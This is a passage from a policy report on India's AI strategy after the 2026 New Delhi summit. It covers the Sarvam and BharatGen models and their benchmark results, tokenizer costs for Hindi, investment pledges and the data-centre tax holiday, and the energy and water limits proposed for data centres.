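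His most specific suggestion concerns CPUs, the general-purpose processors that work alongside GPUs. Data centres' demand for them rose in late 2025, partly because running AI models uses them more heavily. Packaging and testing CPUs is easier than making advanced GPUs, and India is already building factories for this kind of work.

Apple already accounts for $50 billion of exports from India, mostly by assembling devices there. It buys chips from more than a dozen factories run by TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Nvidia's GPUs. Bhandari thinks India could also move from assembling Apple's devices to helping supply its chips, which would give India a place in a supply chain that matters to TSMC.

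This plan is more realistic than making everything at home, but it might not give India much leverage. Packaging CPUs is attractive because it's relatively easy, and a country gains little leverage from work that many others can do. India would need to become much cheaper or larger than its rivals, or move on to harder work, before other countries took a threat to withhold supplies seriously. Bhandari acknowledges that India has had a limited role in global supply chains and would have to export much more.

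The government is still pursuing self-sufficiency. In November S. Krishnan of MeitY said India aimed to develop its own GPU within two years, according to IANS's *India targets indigenous GPU development in 2 years to boost semiconductor ambitions* (2026). An Indian design would reduce the country's dependence on Nvidia, but India would probably still need a foreign factory to make an advanced version. The two strategies can support each other if the engineers who work on the GPU also make India more useful to other chip companies, but they will compete if the GPU takes most of the money.

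### Does wider access mean wider misuse?

Giving more people access to AI also gives it to some who want to do harm. In *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, Dickens (2026) sees a case for spreading superintelligent AI widely, because people could use it to protect their own interests and no one group would hold all the power. But he warns that proliferation would increase the risk of catastrophe from competition, and he would prefer to pause frontier development. Participants in the Oxford workshop strongly favoured wider access, but also wanted safeguards to stop openness from spreading risks.

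The best reply is that the danger depends on what people share. The 3-billion-parameter model in the example above needs less than one five-thousandth of the compute of a frontier training run, and a dataset of spoken Tamil would not help someone make a virus. People also have to apply to use India's pool, so the government can reject a suspicious project or stop one that is already running. Open models lack this safeguard because nobody can recall a model after its developer has published it.

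This reply works well for most of what the summit proposed, but even small amounts of compute can be harmful. Someone can remove a capable open model's safeguards with far less computing time than it took to train the model. The evidence on biological weapons that Bengio and colleagues reviewed is a reason to take this seriously. Developers should therefore test the most capable models for dangerous abilities before publishing them, and operators of shared compute should check what users plan to do with the models they bring. Neither precaution would prevent a start-up from training a model for farmers.

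## The Indian models shown at the summit

Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, received the largest single allocation of chips from India's subsidised pool. It used them to train two language models, which it announced at the summit. BharatGen, a state-funded project led by the engineering university IIT Bombay, launched a third, called Param2. India could instead adapt a foreign model that is free to download, so the dispute is over what it gains by training its own.

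### What Sarvam and BharatGen built

All three models use a design called a *mixture of experts*. An ordinary language model uses all its parameters for every token. In a mixture of experts, developers split much of each layer into many small networks, called experts. For each token, a component called the router scores the experts and sends the token only to the few with the highest scores.

Sarvam's larger model has 128 experts and uses eight for each token, plus one that always runs, according to *Sarvam 105b*, documentation from the cloud company Vultr. It therefore uses only about a tenth of its parameters at a time. This reduces the computation for each token, but the whole model still has to fit in memory because the router could send the next token to any expert.

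Most of the figures below come from the developers' own descriptions, Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* and BharatGen's *Param2-17B-A2.4B-Thinking*. The compute row is an estimate that assumes six operations per active parameter per token.

| | Sarvam 30B | Sarvam 105B | Param2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 30 billion | 105 billion | 17 billion |
| Parameters used per token | 2.4 billion | 10.3 billion | 2.4 billion |
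| Training data | 16 trillion tokens | 12 trillion tokens | 22 trillion tokens |
| Estimated training compute | 2.3 × 10^23 operations | 7.4 × 10^23 operations | 3.2 × 10^23 operations |
| Weights | Open | Open | Open |
| Licence | Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use | Apache 2.0 | Non-commercial use only |

Even the largest of these training runs used less than a hundredth of the compute of a frontier run of 10^26 operations.

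Param2 covers English and 22 Indian languages. About half its training data was in English, 19% was code and only 16% was in Indian languages. Sarvam devoted a "substantial portion" of its training to the ten most-spoken Indian languages but published no breakdown.

BharatGen trained Param2 in 24 days on Nvidia H100 chips. Its estimate of the electricity used implies 512 chips and about 295,000 GPU-hours, which would cost roughly $440,000 at the lowest bids in the public pool. The government awarded the project Rs 9.88 billion ($112 million), according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IIT Bombay's BharatGen Leads India’s Big AI Build*. Computing time for this one model can account for very little of the grant, which also has to cover staff, data, failed experiments and several speech and document models.

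Sources disagree on how much public funding Sarvam received. Press Information Bureau's *Sarvam AI Powering a Made-in-India AI Revolution* (2026) puts its "financial and compute support" at Rs 2.47 billion. But Outlook Business' *Govt Offers 100% Subsidy under IndiaAI Mission to Start-ups* gives that figure as the project's total cost and puts the subsidy, for 4,096 H100s, at Rs 987 million (about $10.6 million). That is 40% of the cost, the same discount that Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar described in November. The Press Information Bureau probably mistook the cost for the subsidy. Outlook Business also reports a 100% subsidy for developers of foundation models, so Sarvam may have been eligible for more.

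### How they compare with foreign models

In Sarvam's own tests, its larger model matched foreign models of similar size. In April, the testing company Artificial Analysis ran a broader set of tests, and both Sarvam models scored well below their foreign counterparts.

| Test | Who ran it | Indian model | Foreign models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | Sarvam 105B: 18 | GLM-4.5-Air: 23; gpt-oss-120b: 33 |
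| Intelligence Index | Artificial Analysis | Sarvam 30B: 12 | Qwen3 30B: 22; GLM-4.7-Flash: 30 |
| MMLU Pro (hard exam questions) | Sarvam | Sarvam 105B: 81.7 | GLM-4.5-Air: 81.4; gpt-oss-120b: 80.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | Sarvam | Sarvam 105B: 45.0 | GLM-4.5-Air: 57.6; gpt-oss-120b: 50.6 |
| MMLU (exam questions) in English | BharatGen | Param2: 57.8 | gpt-oss-20b: 66.4; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B: 73.1 |
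| MMLU in Hindi | BharatGen | Param2: 59.2 | gpt-oss-20b: 50.3; DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B: 44.5 |

The two gpt-oss models come from OpenAI, and the other foreign models in the table are Chinese. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) found that both Sarvam models tended to invent answers when they should have declined to answer. On a hard test of command-line work, Sarvam 105B scored 1.5%, compared with 20.5% for GLM-4.5-Air. It did better on some tasks that require a model to act as an agent, beating GLM-4.5-Air on them overall.

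But the Intelligence Index uses English text, so it doesn't measure how well the models do what Sarvam built them for. Sarvam made its own test by translating 110 English prompts into 22 Indian languages. Google's Gemini 3 compared pairs of answers and picked the 105B model's answer 90% of the time on average. That is encouraging, but translated prompts have the weakness that Rachel Sibande's pregnancy example showed. Sarvam published the prompts, so others can at least repeat the test.

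BharatGen's Hindi results are the best evidence here for a home-built model. OpenAI's small model scored 16 points lower in Hindi than in English, while BharatGen's Param2 did about equally well in both. However, BharatGen switched off step-by-step reasoning in all the models, which probably lowered the scores of those designed to rely on it. OpenAI's model also outscored Param2 by 75 to 67 on Sanskriti, a test of knowledge about Indian culture.

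BharatGen released Param2 under a non-commercial licence and warns that the model has had no safety training and isn't ready for use in products. Yet Digital Terminal's *BharatGen Launches 17B Parameter Sovereign Multilingual AI Model*, a report based on the launch announcement, says the release lets enterprises start deploying AI applications immediately.

### Why Hindi can cost more than English

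Before a language model can process text, a *tokenizer* cuts it into pieces, called tokens, from a fixed list. Developers build the list from sample text and give common strings their own entries. If the sample is mostly English, common English words become single tokens, while Hindi words break into several.

For example, "Where is the hospital?" typically takes five tokens, one for each word and one for the question mark. The Hindi version, "अस्पताल कहाँ है?" (*aspatal kahan hai?*), has only three words. Computers store it as 13 Hindi letters and signs, two spaces and a question mark. The number of tokens depends on how much Hindi is on the tokenizer's list:

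| Hindi entries on the list | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 3 words + question mark | 4 |
| Single letters and signs | 13 + 2 spaces + question mark | 16 |
| None, so it uses bytes (three for each Hindi letter or sign) | 13 × 3 + 2 spaces + question mark | 42 |

Tokenizers in use usually fall somewhere between these simplified cases. AI companies charge by the token, so in the second case the Hindi question costs about three times as much as the English one. The model also takes longer to write an answer in Hindi, and a conversation reaches its length limit sooner. Param2 can handle only 4,096 tokens at once, or about 1,000 words if each takes four tokens.

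Sarvam designed its tokenizer for all 22 of India's official languages. According to Sarvam's own measurements, the tokenizer needs fewer tokens per word than other open tokenizers, with the largest savings in languages that have little online text, such as Odia, Santali and Manipuri. This is an advantage for a cheap public service, but developers can get some of it without training a model from scratch, by adding Hindi tokens to a foreign open model and continuing its training.

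### What makes a model "sovereign"

Indian officials and companies call these models sovereign but have no agreed definition of the term. The Press Information Bureau's description of Sarvam's platform, "developed, deployed, and governed entirely in India", is mostly about location. It is more useful to call a model *sovereign* if a country's own institutions can run, change and replace it without a foreign supplier's consent. An American model in an Indian data centre could meet Michael Kratsios's definition of sovereignty but might not meet this one.

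The Indian models pass some parts of the test more easily than others:

- **Ownership:** this is their strongest point. Indian organisations developed them, and anyone who has downloaded Sarvam's weights can keep using them, even if the company closes or a foreign firm buys it.
- **Data:** Sarvam prepared its training data in-house, and BharatGen used its own quality filters for 22 languages. But Param2's data is mostly English and code, and some of it comes from the open internet. At the launch Sarvam did not say whether it would publish its data or full training code, according to *Sarvam new AI models launch*. Without them, another Indian team can modify the models but can't rebuild them.
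- **Chips:** the models fail here, because both developers trained on Nvidia's. The chips already in India would keep working if the United States stopped sales, but Sarvam would struggle to get enough new ones for a much larger model.
- **Code:** Sarvam wrote much of its own, but also used two Nvidia toolkits, NeMo and Megatron-LM, according to NVIDIA. Both are open source, so India could keep its copies, though they work best on Nvidia's chips.

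The label therefore describes the finished models reasonably well, but it is much less accurate for India's ability to replace them, because that ability depends on American hardware.

### Building or adapting

Vivek Raghavan, Sarvam's other co-founder, argued in November for building AI in India, warning that the country could become a "digital colony". He compared sending data abroad and buying back AI services to the colonial trade in which India exported cotton and imported cloth. Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026) also quotes him as saying that almost 57% of people prefer to use AI in their own language.

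His argument about data applies to ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's servers, but not to a foreign open model, which an Indian hospital can run on its own computers without sending records abroad. Sarvam sells a similar arrangement. Its Token Factory service, launched that week, runs eight models, six of them Chinese, on chips in India, according to Faisal (2026), in *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model*. Critics objected that a company with public support for building an Indian model should not host foreign ones. Kumar replied that Sarvam had paid for these chips privately and that the service didn't conflict with training its own models.

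The language argument also allows for adapting existing models. Sarvam based its translation model for 22 Indian languages on Google's Gemma 3, as Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3* describes. Sarvam-M, Sarvam's main language model in 2025, was based on a model from the French company Mistral. Artificial Analysis gave Sarvam-M a score of 8, so the new 105B model was a clear improvement. But by April Mistral had released Mistral Small 4, which scored 27. A team that adapted it could have started nine points ahead of Sarvam's 105B model, at least in English.

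A better reason for India to build its own models is that a foreign developer can stop releasing open models or change the licence for new ones. India would then be left with an ageing model and nobody with the experience to train its successor. Kumar argued in July that India needs its own ability to build models for a variety of uses, according to *Sarvam AI Launches Platform for India-Centric AI Models* (2026).

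Skills are therefore the strongest part of the case. Sarvam's engineers had to prepare trillions of tokens, keep a large training run stable and make the model cheap to use, and they can apply that experience to the next one. But India needs only a few such teams. A start-up that wants a chatbot for farmers should usually adapt whichever open model works best in the farmers' language, Indian or foreign. Paying to train a dozen similar models from scratch would mostly spread chips and engineers more thinly.

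### Use, successors and the gap to the frontier

Downloads are a poor guide to how many people use these models. By early December, the government's AIKosh platform had recorded 764 downloads of Sarvam 105B, according to Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b* (2026). AIKosh showed only 94 downloads of Param2, but Hugging Face, the main international site for open models, recorded more than 37,000 in a single month. Automated systems can download the same model many times, so the Hugging Face figure is not a count of developers.

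Sarvam uses the 105B model in its assistant, Indus, and the 30B model for telephone agents. In February the government said Sarvam's conversation service had handled over 100 million interactions. That was before the weights of the new models were public, so the figure mainly shows demand for voice services in Indian languages. BharatGen is further behind. In November it was still moving from building models to deploying them, according to Kanchwala in *BharatGen Adds Bankers, Generals & A Google Engineer To Advisory Board*.

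Indian developers released several more models in November. BharatGen launched Patram 1.5, which reads scanned and handwritten documents. Chariot, another start-up that the IndiaAI Mission supports, launched an 11-billion-parameter model for English and ten Indian languages. *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (Faisal, 2026) describes the release as India's first home-grown foundation models, although Sarvam and BharatGen had released theirs months earlier.

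The most important development was Sarvam's upgrade of its 105B model on 22 November. In the company's internal tests, the new version averaged 73.9 on eight measures of conversation and tool use, compared with 74.0 for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Kanchwala, in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*, puts its price at less than a fifth of Gemini's. This introductory price lasts until the end of 2026, according to Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*.

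Flash-Lite is Google's light model for high-volume work, so matching it doesn't put Sarvam near the frontier. A cheap model at this level may still be what India needs for a service that answers millions of simple questions. In the last independent comparison, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led an earlier round of the Intelligence Index with 51, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, while Sarvam's 105B model scored 18 in April. Artificial Analysis had no score for the upgraded model on its current index in late November, and frontier developers have released much stronger models since GPT-5.2.

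Sarvam now plans a model with a trillion parameters. Kumar said at the summit that the company didn't want to scale "mindlessly", but Raghavan said in November that small models could not do the work he had in mind, including coding, cybersecurity and the study of biological molecules. A larger model could narrow the gap, but it would also bring India closer to the frontier risks it had mostly left to others at the summit.

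## The investment pledges and what became of them

On Friday 20 February, Ashwini Vaishnaw called the summit a "grand success" and said that companies had committed more than $250 billion to AI infrastructure in India. But Nolan reported that policymakers at the summit found it more like a trade fair than a diplomatic gathering. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told her that anyone who saw only the photo opportunities would think it was about "Silicon Valley's Impact in India".

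Both descriptions could be right, since a trade fair is useful if it brings a country the data centres it needs. But pledges cost nothing to make, and companies had announced some of these before the summit.

### How $200 billion became $250 billion

Vaishnaw used two figures that measure different things. Earlier in the week he forecast that more than $200 billion would flow into India's AI industry over the next two years, according to the Press Information Bureau. His Friday figure was a total of commitments, most of which run for much longer than two years. Reuters' *Tech giants pledge investments worth billions of dollars to India* (2026) quotes him as saying that infrastructure pledges had "already crossed $250 billion", but also gives a total of "more than $200 billion" in its own words. Both numbers have circulated since.

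The $250 billion covers data centres, computing capacity, connectivity and power systems, according to Deccan Chronicle's *$250 Billion Infra Commitments Secured at AI Summit* (2026). Vaishnaw counted a separate $20 billion for "deep tech", meaning start-ups that develop difficult new technology. Entrepreneur India's *India to See Over $200 Billion in AI Investments* reported that he had earlier put venture capital commitments at about $17 billion.

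The main text of Outlook Business' *AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with 88 Nations & Organisations* (2026) greatly understates the totals, giving ₹250 billion and $20 million, although its summary has the right figures. At ₹93 to the dollar, ₹250 billion is about $2.7 billion.

### What the companies promised

The table lists the five largest pledges and the two partnerships between American AI developers and Indian companies. The details come mainly from Fortune (2026), Nolan and The Asia Group.

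| Company | Amount | Period | Purpose | First announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance and its subsidiary Jio | $110 billion | Seven years | Data centres and other AI infrastructure | At the summit |
| Adani Group | $100 billion | By 2035 | Data centres running on renewable energy | At the summit |
| Amazon | $35 billion | By 2030 | Its operations in India, including AI | Before the summit |
| Microsoft | $17.5 billion | Four years | Cloud and AI infrastructure | December 2025 |
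| Google | $15 billion | Five years | An AI hub in Visakhapatnam, a port city in Andhra Pradesh | October 2025 |
| OpenAI and Tata Consultancy Services (TCS) | Not given | Not given | 100 megawatts (MW) of data-centre capacity for OpenAI, with room to grow to 1,000 MW | At the summit |
| Anthropic and Infosys | Not given | Not given | Adding Anthropic's models to Infosys's AI platform, first for telecoms companies | At the summit |

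The five amounts total $277.5 billion. Reliance and Adani account for $210 billion of that, which is enough to explain the claim of "more than $200 billion". The other $67.5 billion, about a quarter, comes from American companies that had announced their plans before the summit.

It is unclear which pledges Vaishnaw included in his $250 billion. The other new infrastructure deals with published amounts were much smaller, such as the Indian cloud company Yotta's plan to spend $2–3 billion on Nvidia chips. His total therefore probably included some of the older American pledges, unless he put a very high value on deals with unpublished amounts.

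Microsoft also said it was on course to invest $50 billion across the Global South by 2030. That figure probably includes the $17.5 billion for India, so adding the $50 billion to India's total would be a mistake.

Some money may also be counted in both Adani's and Google's pledges. Adani's finance chief said in 2025 that the group would invest in Google's Visakhapatnam project, and Ekantipur (2025), a Nepali news outlet, put the amount at about $5 billion. Adani's data-centre company, AdaniConneX, is developing its campuses in the city with Google, according to The New Indian Express' *AdaniConneX's Vizag data centres to use air cooling, cut freshwater consumption* (2026). If Adani counts that $5 billion towards its $100 billion, part of the pledge also predates the summit.

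### How fast the money could arrive

If each company spent its pledged money evenly, Reliance would invest about $16 billion a year, Adani $10 billion, Amazon $7 billion, Microsoft $4.4 billion and Google $3 billion. The total would be about $40 billion a year, or $80 billion over two years. To meet Vaishnaw's forecast of $200 billion in two years, the companies would have to spend more than twice as fast, and big construction projects usually start slowly.

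Even $40 billion a year would be a huge increase. Companies invested $13–15 billion in Indian data centres between 2020 and 2024, according to figures from the research firm Rubix Data Sciences in *Here's how AI is driving India's data centre investment pipeline* (2026). Rubix expects installed capacity to grow from 1,500 MW in 2025 to 6,500 MW in 2030. To get there, India would have to add an average of 1,000 MW a year, up from 387 MW in 2025.

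The official estimate of announced investment barely changed after the summit. Just before it began, the Press Information Bureau's *Budget 2026–27 Sets the Stage for India as a Global Hub* (2026) reported that nearly $70 billion of data-centre investment was under way and that companies had announced another $90 billion. In July, MeitY still put announced investment at about $90 billion, and the government again said it expected $200 billion in the coming years. Either the ministry was repeating an old number or it didn't yet regard most of the summit's pledges as projects. Estimates of foreign companies' commitments had not changed much either. IANS's *India's AI ambitions get boost from nearly $80 billion Big Tech investments* (2026) put them at nearly $80 billion that month.

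### The tax holiday

India's main offer to foreign cloud companies is a tax exemption until 2047. The government proposed it in the 2026–27 budget, shortly before the summit. A foreign company that sells cloud services to the world from a data centre in India will pay no Indian tax on that income. It must sell to Indian customers through an Indian reseller, which pays tax on its profits as usual. The Indian company that runs the data centre also pays tax.

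Suppose an American company uses a data centre in Visakhapatnam to sell $300 million of computing a year to customers in Europe. Its Indian subsidiary runs the site at a cost of $100 million.

1. The American company pays no Indian tax on what it earns from the European customers.
2. The subsidiary charges its parent the cost plus 15%, a margin that the tax authorities accept without a detailed check. It receives $115 million and makes a profit of $15 million.
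3. India taxes that profit. At a rate of 25%, it would collect $3.75 million.

Under the original law, a foreign company qualified only if the government approved it by name and it did not own or operate any of the data centre's physical infrastructure, according to International Tax Review's *Rewiring digital nexus*. The data centre needed separate approval from MeitY.

In August the government introduced a bill that removed both individual approvals and made clear that a data-centre operator may lease its building. Nasscom, the Indian technology industry's association, welcomed the change. It had argued against using the exemption to impose "wider investment, capacity, or sourcing conditions", according to Prokerala's *Tax amendment bill a positive step for data centre ecosystem* (2026). President Droupadi Murmu assented to the bill that month, according to The New Indian Express' *Amendment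 to Taxation Act, Payment and Settlement Systems Act get President's assent* (2026).

The exemption costs India little if the servers would otherwise have gone to another country, because India couldn't have taxed them there. But Google, Microsoft and Amazon had made their pledges before the budget. For those projects, the government may be giving up revenue to attract investment that was coming anyway. The exemption is easier to defend if it persuades these companies to expand or brings in new ones.

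### From a pledge to a working data centre

A pledge is a statement of intent that a company can shrink or delay without owing anyone anything. A contract gives at least two parties duties to each other. A permit lets a company build but doesn't normally require it to. None of these provides computing until a site has power, chips and customers.

Governments and companies often announce investments at an early stage as if they were final. In November, N. Chandrababu Naidu, the chief minister of Andhra Pradesh, said his state had attracted investment proposals worth Rs 32.49 trillion (about $350 billion) since June 2024. They included 303 memoranda of understanding that he expected companies to sign at one business conference, according to Aruna (2026), in *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028*. The proposals presumably cover many industries, but their total is larger than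 the amount pledged at the summit.

By early December 2026, the projects with a public record had reached very different stages:

| Project | Stage reached | Expected opening |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI hub, Visakhapatnam | Under construction since April | First phase in 2028 |
| Reliance's 168 MW data centre for Meta, Jamnagar | Agreement announced in June | By mid-2028 |
| Reliance's first 120 MW of AI capacity | Promised at the summit and again in June | End of 2026 |
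| A Rs 314 billion ($3.4 billion) AI data centre near Visakhapatnam | State approval in August | Not given |
| HCLTech's $4.4 billion AI data centre, Odisha | Plan announced in July | Not given |

Google has made the most visible progress. Alexander Smith, who runs its Asia-Pacific infrastructure and energy work, said in late August that the first phase would take another 24 to 30 months and the whole project about five years. The Japanese blog post *Google、ヴィシャーカーパトナムに1GWのAIハブ* (Deshmukh, 2026) summarises his interview with Business Standard. Naidu has since promised an inauguration on 15 August 2028, India's Independence Day, slightly before the earliest date in Smith's estimate. The finished hub's 1,000 MW would equal two thirds of India's total data-centre capacity in 2025.

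The Meta agreement is the clearest case of a deal that went beyond a pledge. Reliance will build and run the site, and Meta will lease capacity there, with an option to expand. This gives Reliance a customer before it builds, which should make the project easier to finance.

Reliance's own 120 MW of capacity is the first test of its $110 billion pledge. *AI Impact Summit* (Kariappa, 2026) reported in February that the capacity would come online later in the year. Reliance repeated the promise at its annual meeting in June (Yadav, 2026, *Reliance AGM 2026*). By early December, there was no sign that it had opened. A delay of a few months would not matter much in a seven-year plan, but no other part of the pledge had a deadline this soon.

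The source of the $110 billion is also unclear. Jio Platforms raised Rs 302 billion (about $3.2 billion) in October in what it called India's largest share offering to date, and used Rs 275 billion of it to repay loans early, according to Milwaukee Sun's *Jio Platforms reports 13.7% rise in Q2 FY27 profit* (2026). Lower debt may help the group borrow for data centres later, but the sale directly funded few of them, and the full amount would have covered only 3% of the pledge.

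Some smaller deals had more definite financing. A group led by the American investment firm Blackstone put $600 million of equity into Neysa, an Indian AI cloud start-up that wanted to borrow another $600 million. It is unclear how much of their pledges Microsoft and Amazon have spent, or how far OpenAI and TCS have got with their data centre.

### Does India gain more than the buildings?

Jobs are the weakest part of the case for these projects. In its order approving the $3.4 billion data centre near Visakhapatnam, the state government expects up to 1,000 jobs, according to Business Standard's *Andhra approves ₹31,387-crore green AI data centre project in Visakhapatnam* (2026). That is at least $3.4 million per job. The job figure probably leaves out temporary construction work and suppliers, but most of the cost of an AI data centre is equipment. The investor Vinod Khosla predicted in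 February that AI would wipe out jobs in IT and outsourced business services within five years. If he is even partly right, data centres could replace very few of the lost jobs.

On 1 December, Google also announced a factory in Visakhapatnam that will assemble complete AI computing systems, and a logistics hub that other companies can use. The New Indian Express' *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (2026) also describes training in solar power and battery storage. Smith had earlier promised basic IT and AI courses for 10,000 local women. Assembling the systems would give Indian engineers experience with advanced equipment, though Google would still have to obtain the chips.

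Gulf News' *Why Google’s massive $15b AI data centre in India has sparked protests* (2026) reports local opposition to the project despite the promised jobs. Activists want Andhra Pradesh to stop approving new data centres until there is more evidence of their effects, including on power and water, according to The New Indian Express' *Power, water, jobs* (2026).

Computing capacity in India also doesn't necessarily serve Indians. Reliance and Meta said that the Jamnagar site would serve "Meta's global infrastructure", including its core business (The Pioneer, *RIL, Meta partner to develop 168 MW AI enabled data centre*, 2026). *Meta strikes its first India data-centre deal with Reliance* (Constantin, 2026) attributes such deals to the search for cheaper power and land. An Indian start-up gains nothing from chips that Meta uses to run its own services. Google's hub looks more useful because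 the company intends it to support AI applications and Indian-language tools within the country (Dhruvaraj, *Google’s $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services*, 2026).

The complaint that India will merely host foreign companies' servers is partly right. It fits Meta's lease and OpenAI's deal with TCS, in which Indian companies supply the buildings and American ones decide what runs inside. It fits HCLTech's plan less well. *India's HCLTech plans US$4.4B AI data center* (Hsiao, 2026) reported that the Indian IT company is working with the state of Odisha and Sarvam. Reliance and Adani, which pledged three quarters of the total value of the five largest pledges, are Indian too, though they may rent much of their capacity to foreign customers.

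A company that is Indian on paper may be controlled from abroad. A foreign cloud company can use the tax holiday through a subsidiary registered in India, which then counts as the Indian operator. The Blackstone group's investment gave it a controlling stake in Neysa, so Neysa's Indian founders may no longer make the decisions about a cloud service with a planned 20,000 GPUs.

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI developer Mistral, said in his speech at the summit that every government and hospital using AI needs access to the "turn-on and turn-off button". If Meta left Jamnagar, Reliance would keep a building with power and network connections and could look for another tenant. But an Indian hospital using an American company's model could lose the service overnight, even if the servers were nearby.

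India gains some leverage from the buildings. Google can't move a $15 billion hub to another country, so once the hub is running, the company will need to stay on good terms with the state and national governments. But the chips inside will need replacing every few years, and Google could put the new ones elsewhere. The national government has also weakened its position by promising not to tax much of the income until 2047.

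At the summit, the Emirati company G42 and the American chipmaker Cerebras announced a supercomputer in India that universities, start-ups, small companies and the government will be able to use. The government could have required something similar in return for the tax holiday, such as a small share of each company's computing time for Indian researchers at cost. Nasscom's objection to such conditions is reasonable if they would drive investors away, but a company that has already started building is unlikely to leave over a few per cent of its capacity.

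## Energy, water and the environment

Less than three weeks before the summit, the Indian government's annual Economic Survey warned that AI data centres could severely strain the country's grids and groundwater. The survey urged caution because power, finance and especially water were limited, according to *Economic Survey flags power, water, GPU bottlenecks* (Padmanabhan, 2026).

Nothing that governments endorsed under the summit's "Planet" theme appears to limit how much electricity or water a data centre may use. Experts advising the summit did propose limits, which India could still apply to the data centres that companies have pledged to build.

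### What the resilience group recommended

The working group on resilience, innovation and efficiency wrote the voluntary guiding principles that 22 countries endorsed. The principles promote "resource-conscious" AI and support the development of metrics for energy and water efficiency, according to Singh and colleagues. The Coalition for Sustainable AI, an informal network that Emmanuel Macron launched at the Paris summit, quotes a clause that encourages countries to consider using public procurement to favour efficient hardware and models. A health ministry could apply it by comparing the energy use of rival chatbots before buying one, but the ministry would still be following the clause if it then bought the least efficient chatbot, because the clause only encourages countries to consider favouring efficiency.

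The Resilience, Innovation and Efficiency Working Group's *Playbook for Advancing Resilient AI Infrastructure* (2026) makes 24 recommendations, with examples, and sorts countries into four types according to their clean power and other resources, such as capital, skills and water. India probably belongs with the "AI-Energy Accelerators", which have money and skills but too little reliable clean power. The group suggests that these countries release grid capacity in phases and favour projects that commit to measurable efficiency.

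The third document is a paper by an expert group on AI and climate: Ghosh, Chugh and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendations Report of the Expert Engagement Group on AI and Climate*, proposed specific limits on two measures:

- ***Power usage effectiveness* (PUE)** is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. A PUE of 1.5 means that cooling and other equipment add 50%.
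- ***Water usage effectiveness* (WUE)** is the number of litres of water a data centre uses for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) its computers use.

| Document | Target | Measures | Reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guiding principles | No known figure | Support for developing metrics | No duty |
| Playbook | None of its own, but examples from other countries | PUE, WUE and a similar measure for carbon | Mostly non-binding methods |
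| Expert paper | PUE of at most 1.2; WUE of 1.0 in 2027, falling to 0.25 or less by 2035 | PUE, WUE and energy per task, among others | Compulsory reports for each site, with outside audits |

The playbook suggests compulsory reporting for countries with plenty of clean power but little capital or skilled labour. Asking less of countries that are short of clean power is odd, because a wasteful data centre does more damage there. The group could also have copied the binding EU scheme that the playbook describes, under which data centres above 500 kilowatts must disclose their energy and water use every year.

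Of the three, only the expert paper proposes limits strict enough to change how companies build, but it is advice that governments don't have to follow.

### How Paris compares

Endorsers of the Paris statement promised to "continue to take concrete actions aligned with a sustainable and inclusive AI", according to the copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025). India's declaration dropped the word "sustainable", but neither text capped energy or water use.

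The Paris summit also led to better measurement. Down To Earth's *AI Action Summit* reported that the International Energy Agency (IEA) would open an observatory to collect data on AI's electricity needs. Unlike most of the New Delhi platforms, the IEA has permanent staff to keep the data up to date.

There was more continuity than the wording suggests. France co-chaired the New Delhi group, which set up the Resilient AI Challenge, a competition to shrink AI models and save energy without losing accuracy. Twenty-three countries and international organisations support the Coalition for Sustainable AI, about as many as endorsed India's principles.

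### Where the electricity and water go

A data centre's computers turn nearly all their electricity into heat, which the operator has to remove. Cooling can take 30–40% of a data centre's electricity, according to Ghosh and colleagues. Many sites cool their equipment by evaporating water, which then can't return to the local supply. Closed systems reuse the same water, and air cooling needs hardly any, but both often use more electricity.

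The playbook cites an estimate that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took 42.4 million kWh over about 15 weeks. But the experts estimate that everyday use accounts for 80–90% of a model's lifetime carbon footprint.

The electricity that a task needs depends on three things:

electricity per task = operations × electricity per operation × PUE

A smaller model needs fewer operations, and developers can make one by training it to imitate a larger model. DistilBERT, for example, is 40% smaller than the Google model it imitates and runs 60% faster, but keeps 97% of the larger model's accuracy. Better chips use less electricity per operation. Operators can also limit the power their existing chips draw. In one set of experiments, this saved 12–15% of the energy and made tasks take only about 3% longer. Better cooling lowers the PUE.

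### Why total use can still rise

Suppose a helpline for farmers switches to a model that needs a fifth of the operations. It also moves to chips that use half the electricity per operation, in a data centre with a PUE of 1.2 instead of 1.5. Each answer then takes 8% of the electricity it did before:

0.2 × 0.5 × (1.2 ÷ 1.5) = 0.08

If the improved helpline attracts 20 times as many questions, its total use rises by 60%, because 0.08 × 20 = 1.6. Use rises by the same amount without any new callers if the helpline becomes an AI agent that runs the model 20 times for each request.

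Data centres worldwide used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to the IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025*. The trade publication Enlit reported that electricity use in AI-focused data centres rose 50%, even though the electricity needed per task has been falling by at least a factor of ten each year. If both figures describe the same kind of work, these data centres did about 15 times as much of it as the year before (1.5 ÷ 0.1).

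Economists call this a *rebound effect* when the savings cause the extra use, for instance by making AI cheaper. Not all of the growth is rebound, since companies would have launched many new AI services anyway. Without the savings, the same services would have needed far more electricity. But the IEA expects AI's electricity demand to triple by 2030, according to w.media's *Data center power demand will double by 2030*, so efficiency alone is unlikely to keep the total down.

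### India's power supply

India had about 1.5 gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity in 2025. The Economic Survey forecasts about 4 GW by 2030, while Singh and colleagues forecast 9 GW. The power ministry's highest estimate of demand is 26.3 GW by 2031–32, according to CarbonCopy's *How Should India Power Its Data Centres?*. That is more than six times the Economic Survey's figure, although both are official and their dates are only a year or two apart. This gap makes it very hard to plan transmission lines, which can take a decade to build.

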